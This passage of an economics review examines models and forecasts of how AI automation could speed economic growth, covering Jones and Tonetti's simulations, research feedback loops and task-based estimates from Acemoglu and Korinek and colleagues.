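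A firm can chain more steps together when the ones AI can do are next to each other. If AI can do steps two, three and four, a person checks once, but if it can do only steps one, three and five, the person checks three times. Two jobs may therefore automate at very different speeds even if AI can do the same share of steps in each.

The study finds some support for this in data on which tasks people give to Claude. Tasks that AI performs tend to sit next to each other in a workflow. The same kind of task is more likely to go to AI when its neighbours do, and AI does fewer of the tasks that suit it when they are scattered through a workflow. A language model supplied the order of tasks for occupations, but the study finds similar patterns in business processes that practitioners had put in order. These comparisons between workflows support the idea that neighbouring tasks go to AI together,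 but they can't confirm that firms switch suddenly as AI improves.

### The last tenth of a job

Dario Amodei argued in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks under what conditions this would happen. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents could spend more time on strategy, which would improve the service. Lower prices might also bring in new clients. But if clients don't want much more legal work, firms will need fewer lawyers.

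If the last tenth does expand, data on employment and hours will not show how far automation has gone. Lawyers would work as many hours as before, all on tasks that used to fill a tenth of their day. Growth models similarly assume that displaced workers can move to the remaining human tasks.

However, low substitution makes this less likely within a single profession. Suppose the price of legal work and the human time it takes both fall tenfold. With incomes unchanged and an elasticity of demand of 0.3, clients would buy only about twice as much, and the profession would need a fifth as many lawyers. It would keep them all only if the elasticity were at least 1 or quality improved enough to attract the extra demand. Otherwise, most would have to find human tasks in other fields.

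Gans draws on a theory of production in which one poor component spoils the whole product. In work with Avi Goldfarb, he argues that when a machine takes over one task, a worker can give more attention to the others and do them better. If those tasks were the bottleneck, the whole service improves. For example, a radiologist who no longer sorts routine scans could spend longer on difficult diagnoses. Output statistics may miss part of this gain because they don't always capture quality.

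The remaining tasks may also demand more skill than the ones that disappear. Gans cites research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on how automation changes the expertise a job requires. When software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk still handles exceptions, solves problems and deals with clients. Wages can then rise while employment falls, because fewer people are qualified. In that case, moving displaced workers to the remaining human tasks would add less to output than the growth models assume, at least until they retrained.

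## Simulations and expert forecasts of future growth

The formula x/(1−σ) gives growth for an assumed automation rate. In the second half of their paper, Jones and Tonetti model what determines that rate. In their full model, output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines automate more tasks, which raises output again. They use the model to simulate the US economy from 2020 into the next century.

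### How automation feeds on itself

The model economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on research, which adds to a single stock of ideas. New ideas make machines much better at their tasks and people slightly better at theirs. Firms automate a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker, so x depends on how fast machines improve relative to workers. Ideas also get harder to find. Each 1% increase in the stock of ideas makes further research 3% less productive (β = 3).

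Suppose output rises by 1%. Research spending then rises by 1% too, which eventually adds a third of 1% to the stock of ideas. If machine productivity responds to new ideas as it has in US private business, machines become about 1.4% more productive and people about 0.2%. Firms automate more tasks and invest in more capital, and output rises by a further 0.95%. That extra output pays for more research, which raises output by another 0.9%, and so on.

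Jones and Tonetti call this multiplier Φ. In the case where people always keep some tasks but their share approaches zero, their values give

Φ = (0.5 + 0.57 × machine response) / β

The machine response is the percentage by which machines improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1%. It is about 4.1 for private business. The equivalent figure for people is 0.5. The long-run ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.57.

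If Φ is above 1, each round of feedback is larger than the last, and output becomes infinite in finite time. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at a constant rate:

long-run growth = population growth × Φ / (1 − Φ)

With Φ at 0.95 and a population growing by 1% a year, long-run growth is 19% a year, but this figure is sensitive to population growth. If the population grew by a third of 1% a year, the formula would give about 6%, and if the population stopped growing, income per person would eventually stop growing too.

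Jones and Tonetti also express Φ in terms of the automation rate at the start of the simulation:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%

Here 0.5% is the yearly rate at which people improve at their tasks, and 3% is the yearly growth of total output. At σ = 0.3, Φ exceeds 1 when x is above about 1.75% a year. The historical estimate of x is 1.7%, with a margin of error much wider than the gap between that estimate and 1.75%. So we can't tell from the historical data whether this feedback is strong enough to eventually make output infinite.

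The answer makes little difference to this century, because a Φ just above 1 works extremely slowly. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the wait:

years until output is infinite ≈ 1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate)

If Φ were 1.05 and growth began at 2% a year, the growth explosion would take 1,000 years to arrive. It would come soon only if Φ were well above 1 and growth were already high.

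### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti run the model with two sets of values. In the first, AI continues the pattern of past automation in private business. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as machines in the computer industry have. The next table shows the results from their March 2026 draft.

| | AI continues past patterns | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
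|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain on workers | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Automation rate (x) at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2040 | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| Income in 2040, compared with constant 2% growth | 1.03 times | 2.4 times |

On the slow path, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. Jones and Tonetti write that growth reaches 2.5% by 2075, but the labels on their chart show this happening nearer 2060, which fits the income figure better. They also run versions in which 3% of tasks are never automated and versions in which all tasks eventually are. For the first 75 years, these paths look the same as the main one.

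Feedback may explain little of even the modest acceleration on the slow path. To match the historical data, the simulation starts with a drag of 0.6% a year on productivity from causes other than people and machines, such as misallocated resources. Jones and Tonetti assume that this drag slowly disappears, which would eventually add 0.6 percentage points to growth even if x never rose. That is more than the path's whole increase in growth, from 2.0% to 2.5%.

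On the fast path, growth is 6.1% in 2030, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks are never automated. The rough formula gives a wait of 23 years, but the wait is about 40 years in the full simulation. Jones and Tonetti attribute the longer wait to weak links, because people keep doing some essential tasks until near the end.

The fast path starts in 2020 and has growth rising above 5% by 2026, which has not happened. If the same path began in 2026 instead, growth would pass 6% in 2036 and approach 10% in 2046.

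Charles Jones showed a newer version in May 2026, with the fast path renamed "Moore's Law Everywhere". Growth on that path reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor. If the values resemble those in the March draft, machines improve more slowly than the name suggests. Their advantage over workers would grow 9.5% a year and take more than seven years to double, whereas Moore's law doubles chip performance about every two years.

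The slow path has barely changed between versions, although σ has fallen. The January draft had output 4% above trend in 2040 and 19% in 2060. The March figures were 3% and 13%, and the May figures were 4% and 15%. The results are stable because every version must reproduce the same past growth. If a lower σ makes past automation account for less of that growth, other sources must account for more.

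### Whether the past is the right guide

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that nothing in the model is specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago, so he doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects AI to be different. He was responding to the January draft, before Jones and Tonetti added the fast path.

One of his objections is that new ideas in the model improve machines by the same percentage at every task, while in practice inventors have a strong incentive to work on bottlenecks. They do have this incentive, since the tasks people still do account for more than half of all income. However, they have had it since 1950, so the 1.7% estimate already includes its past effect. Directed research would change the forecast only if AI made bottleneck tasks easier to automate than they used to be, as well as more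 profitable.

Coey also suggests that AI may make ideas easier to find by helping scientists combine earlier work and search more efficiently. In the model, if β fell from 3 to 2 on the slow path, Φ would rise from 0.95 to 1.43. By the rough formula, output would then become infinite after nearly 120 years. Easier research alone would not bring rapid growth soon, because the economy would still start with slow automation.

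Coey's more far-reaching proposal is to treat AI as "digital workers". Firms could add these much faster than the human population grows, easing the labour shortage that keeps growth slow in the simulations. Machines in the model can already do human tasks, so the change would matter mainly if digital workers were cheaper to copy or improved faster than ordinary capital. They would also have to do the tasks that are now bottlenecks, many of which are physical. He concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

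Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. He thinks robots will do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that AI will outperform people at every task that growth requires. He argues that σ stops mattering once no human bottlenecks remain. This is only partly right, because a low σ also lets slowly improving machines hold back the rest of the economy. He expects such limits himself and gives energy as the main example.

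His date is possible in Jones and Tonetti's framework, but even with full automation in 2030, machines would have to improve by 10% a year for growth to reach 30% by about 2041. The least certain part of his argument is the assumption that the fast trend in METR's time horizons carries over to physical tasks.

The model can produce very fast automation if machines improve fast enough. In the March calibration, the human share of tasks shrinks by 1% each time machines become 3.5% to 4% cheaper relative to workers. If that relative cost halved every year at every task, x would be 17% to 20%, close to the 21% that explosive growth requires. The price of running AI at a given level of ability has fallen faster than that. The two sides therefore disagree about how much of the economy's work will follow the price of AI and how much will follow the price of trucks and buildings.

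Jones has several reasons for trusting the longer record. In the essay that Conversable Economist summarises, he argues that automation has helped produce new ideas before. Many inventions since the 1870s also automated part of research, through better scientific instruments, yet long-run growth did not change. In his slides, he notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. He still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

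The examples of slow adoption are good evidence that a capable technology can take decades to spread. They are weaker evidence for the model's dates, because firms in the model switch to a machine as soon as it is cheaper, and adding a delay would make both paths slower. We also can't infer from the past how quickly machines will become able to do more tasks. Jones and Tonetti describe their two paths as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture, but an economy in which AI also masters physical work by 2030 would lie outside that range.

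### When AI research speeds itself up

The model has one stock of ideas, so AI research cannot advance faster than other research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors that feed into one another in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In a related column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they note that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their AI models to develop the next ones.

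Their model contains two loops. In the technological loop, progress in one research sector helps another. For example, better software might help design better chips, which could run more software research. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither is strong enough alone.

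Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which AI automates all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. Simulated growth becomes infinite within six years. This seems to contradict Barak's claim, since people still do 95% of the research outside software.

The result must depend on how easily progress at some tasks can make up for slow progress at others. In Benjamin Jones's model of research, with σ at ½, free machines doing 5% of the tasks in an all-human field would speed it up by at most 11%, even if the money saved went to other tasks. If σ were 1, the gain would have no upper limit, and machines a million times as productive as people at those tasks would double the field's speed. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough, so the forecast again depends on x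 once bottlenecks are in the model.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, find that research feedback adds very little by 2030. Korinek co-wrote both papers, but their results differ because their models include different things. In the *Economic Scenarios* model, research receives a share of national output, so AI helps research only by making the economy larger. New ideas make workers more productive but do not automate further tasks.

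In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues simulate, AI raises research spending by roughly a third. This eventually increases the stock of ideas by 10%, but progress takes decades to accumulate, and the gain by 2030 is only 0.6%. They say their estimate is probably a lower bound, because the model cannot produce a research-driven explosion. The simulation still shows that a larger research budget alone will not transform growth within a few years. For that, AI would have to make research much more efficient or lead directly to more automation.

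In a newer version of their review, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up the growth that fully automated production brings, but might not cause such growth on its own. A growth explosion that starts in AI research still has to spread to factories, energy and construction.

### Forecasts built up from tasks

Other economists estimate AI's effect over a few years by adding up savings on individual tasks. The method rests on a result from the economist Charles Hulten. When a change is small, its effect on total productivity equals the cost saving on each affected task multiplied by that task's share of the economy. In the notation-free form of Korinek and colleagues' version,

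productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × share of that work done with AI × saving on each task

For example, if labour earns 60% of income and AI affects 30% of tasks, does 40% of the work on them and saves 45% each time, productivity rises by about 3%. The formula omits σ and the split between replacing and assisting workers because both matter only when the changes are large.

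Daron Acemoglu used this method in 2024 and concluded that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points. Since σ has almost no effect on such estimates, the difference must come from how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it and how much it saves.

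The formula can also be solved for the amount of automation these estimates imply. If AI saves 30% on each task, as Korinek and colleagues assume in their most cautious scenario, Acemoglu's figure implies that AI does less than 6% of all human work after ten years. Even if AI completely replaced people in that work, x would be under 0.6% a year. Aghion and Bunel's figure implies that AI does about 39% of the work. In that case, x would be nearly 5% a year if AI always replaces people, or about 2% if it replaces them half the time and assists them otherwise.

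Korinek and colleagues use a fuller version of the model to compare three scenarios for 2030. They do not treat the scenarios as predictions or give them probabilities. Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, but the model and its assumptions are public. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of the economy's work and did 10% of that, or 1.4% of the total. The 14% is based on how people use Claude, and the 10% on surveys of firms.

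| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI affects in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI's work that replaces people | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Net share of human work automated | 1% | 7% | 27% |
| Average x from mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 8.6% |
| Output in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

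The two rows above the last are calculated from the assumptions in the first four. They include only automation by AI, so any other automation would be additional.

On the curves that Korinek and colleagues use for the extreme scenario, x rises from about 5% during 2027 to 15% during 2029, and output growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. With their σ of ½, the formula x/(1−σ) would give 30% growth when x is 15%. Growth is lower in the scenario partly because AI cuts the cost of each task by about 55%, not to zero, and partly because the economy can't build enough capital in time. Many displaced workers also fail to find new jobs, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

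Korinek and colleagues end their model at 2030, largely because they leave out robotics. In the model, AI can automate only cognitive jobs, which account for 62% of employment, so people would always keep at least 38% of the work. As AI approached that limit, x would fall and the acceleration would fade unless robots took over physical tasks.

They class Acemoglu's forecast with the modest scenario. They class Aghion and Bunel's forecast, the Penn Wharton Budget Model's 2025 projection, and Briggs and Kodnani's 2023 forecast of about 1.5 extra percentage points of productivity growth a year with the substantial one. Aghion and Bunel's figure is less than half of Briggs and Kodnani's, so being in the second group is a poor guide to how fast automation would be under any one forecast, including Penn Wharton's.

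Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what they expected from AI. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight increasingly difficult cognitive tasks, how widely people would use it, how much it would raise productivity and whether it would replace workers. Answers varied widely. Few respondents could be expected to forecast national output directly, so the researchers put the median answers into the model. In the result, output in 2030 was about 8% higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario.

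### What the forecasts disagree about

The next table converts the projections into automation rates. For Jones and Tonetti's fast path, Jones's May version and Bayesian Investor, x is calculated from the growth rate, assuming, as the March draft does, that people improve by 0.5% a year. The ranges for the last two cover σ from 0.2 to 0.3.

| Projection | Growth | Implied x | Automation counted |
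|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | output up 1.6% by 2030 | 0.2% | AI only |
| Acemoglu | under 0.1 extra points a year | under 0.6% | AI only |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow path | 2.0% at the start | 1.7% | all |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | output up 8.3% by 2030 | 1.8% | AI only |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 extra points a year | 2% to 5% | AI only |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast path | 9.6% in 2040 | about 6.5% | all |
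| Jones, May version | 13% in 2040 | 9% to 10% | all |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 15% in 2030 | 8.6% on average, 15% in 2029 | AI only |
| Bayesian Investor | at least 30% by 2040 | at least 21% to 24% | all |

The implied rates differ by a factor of about a hundred. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the growth from a given x by only 40%, so most of the disagreement is about x.

A much higher σ could in principle turn slow automation into fast growth. At σ = 0.87, the top of one published range, an x of 1.7% would produce growth of 13% a year. But the same values would also have made labour about 13% more effective each year since 1950, while the measured figure is 2.3%. To explain that gap, people would have had to become more than 10% worse at their tasks every year. If σ is that high, past automation must have been far slower than Jones and Tonetti estimate.

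The disagreement over x is partly about delay. The net share of human work that AI automates by 2030 is 27 times as high in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario as in their modest one. Greater capability accounts for a factor of 2.5, since AI affects 50% of work instead of 20%. Wider use accounts for a factor of 3. AI replacing people more often instead of assisting them adds a factor of 1.8, and the assumption that no new human tasks appear adds a factor of 2. Two forecasters who agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 could therefore still expect automated shares that differ by a factor of about 11.

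Data on AI use should begin to show which of these scenarios is unfolding before growth data do. Korinek and colleagues find that almost all of the difference in economic outcomes comes after 2027, but on their curves AI's share of all human work diverges earlier. It rises from 1.4% in mid-2026 to about 2% by the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7% in the extreme one. The extreme scenario requires that share to double about every nine or ten months until 2030.
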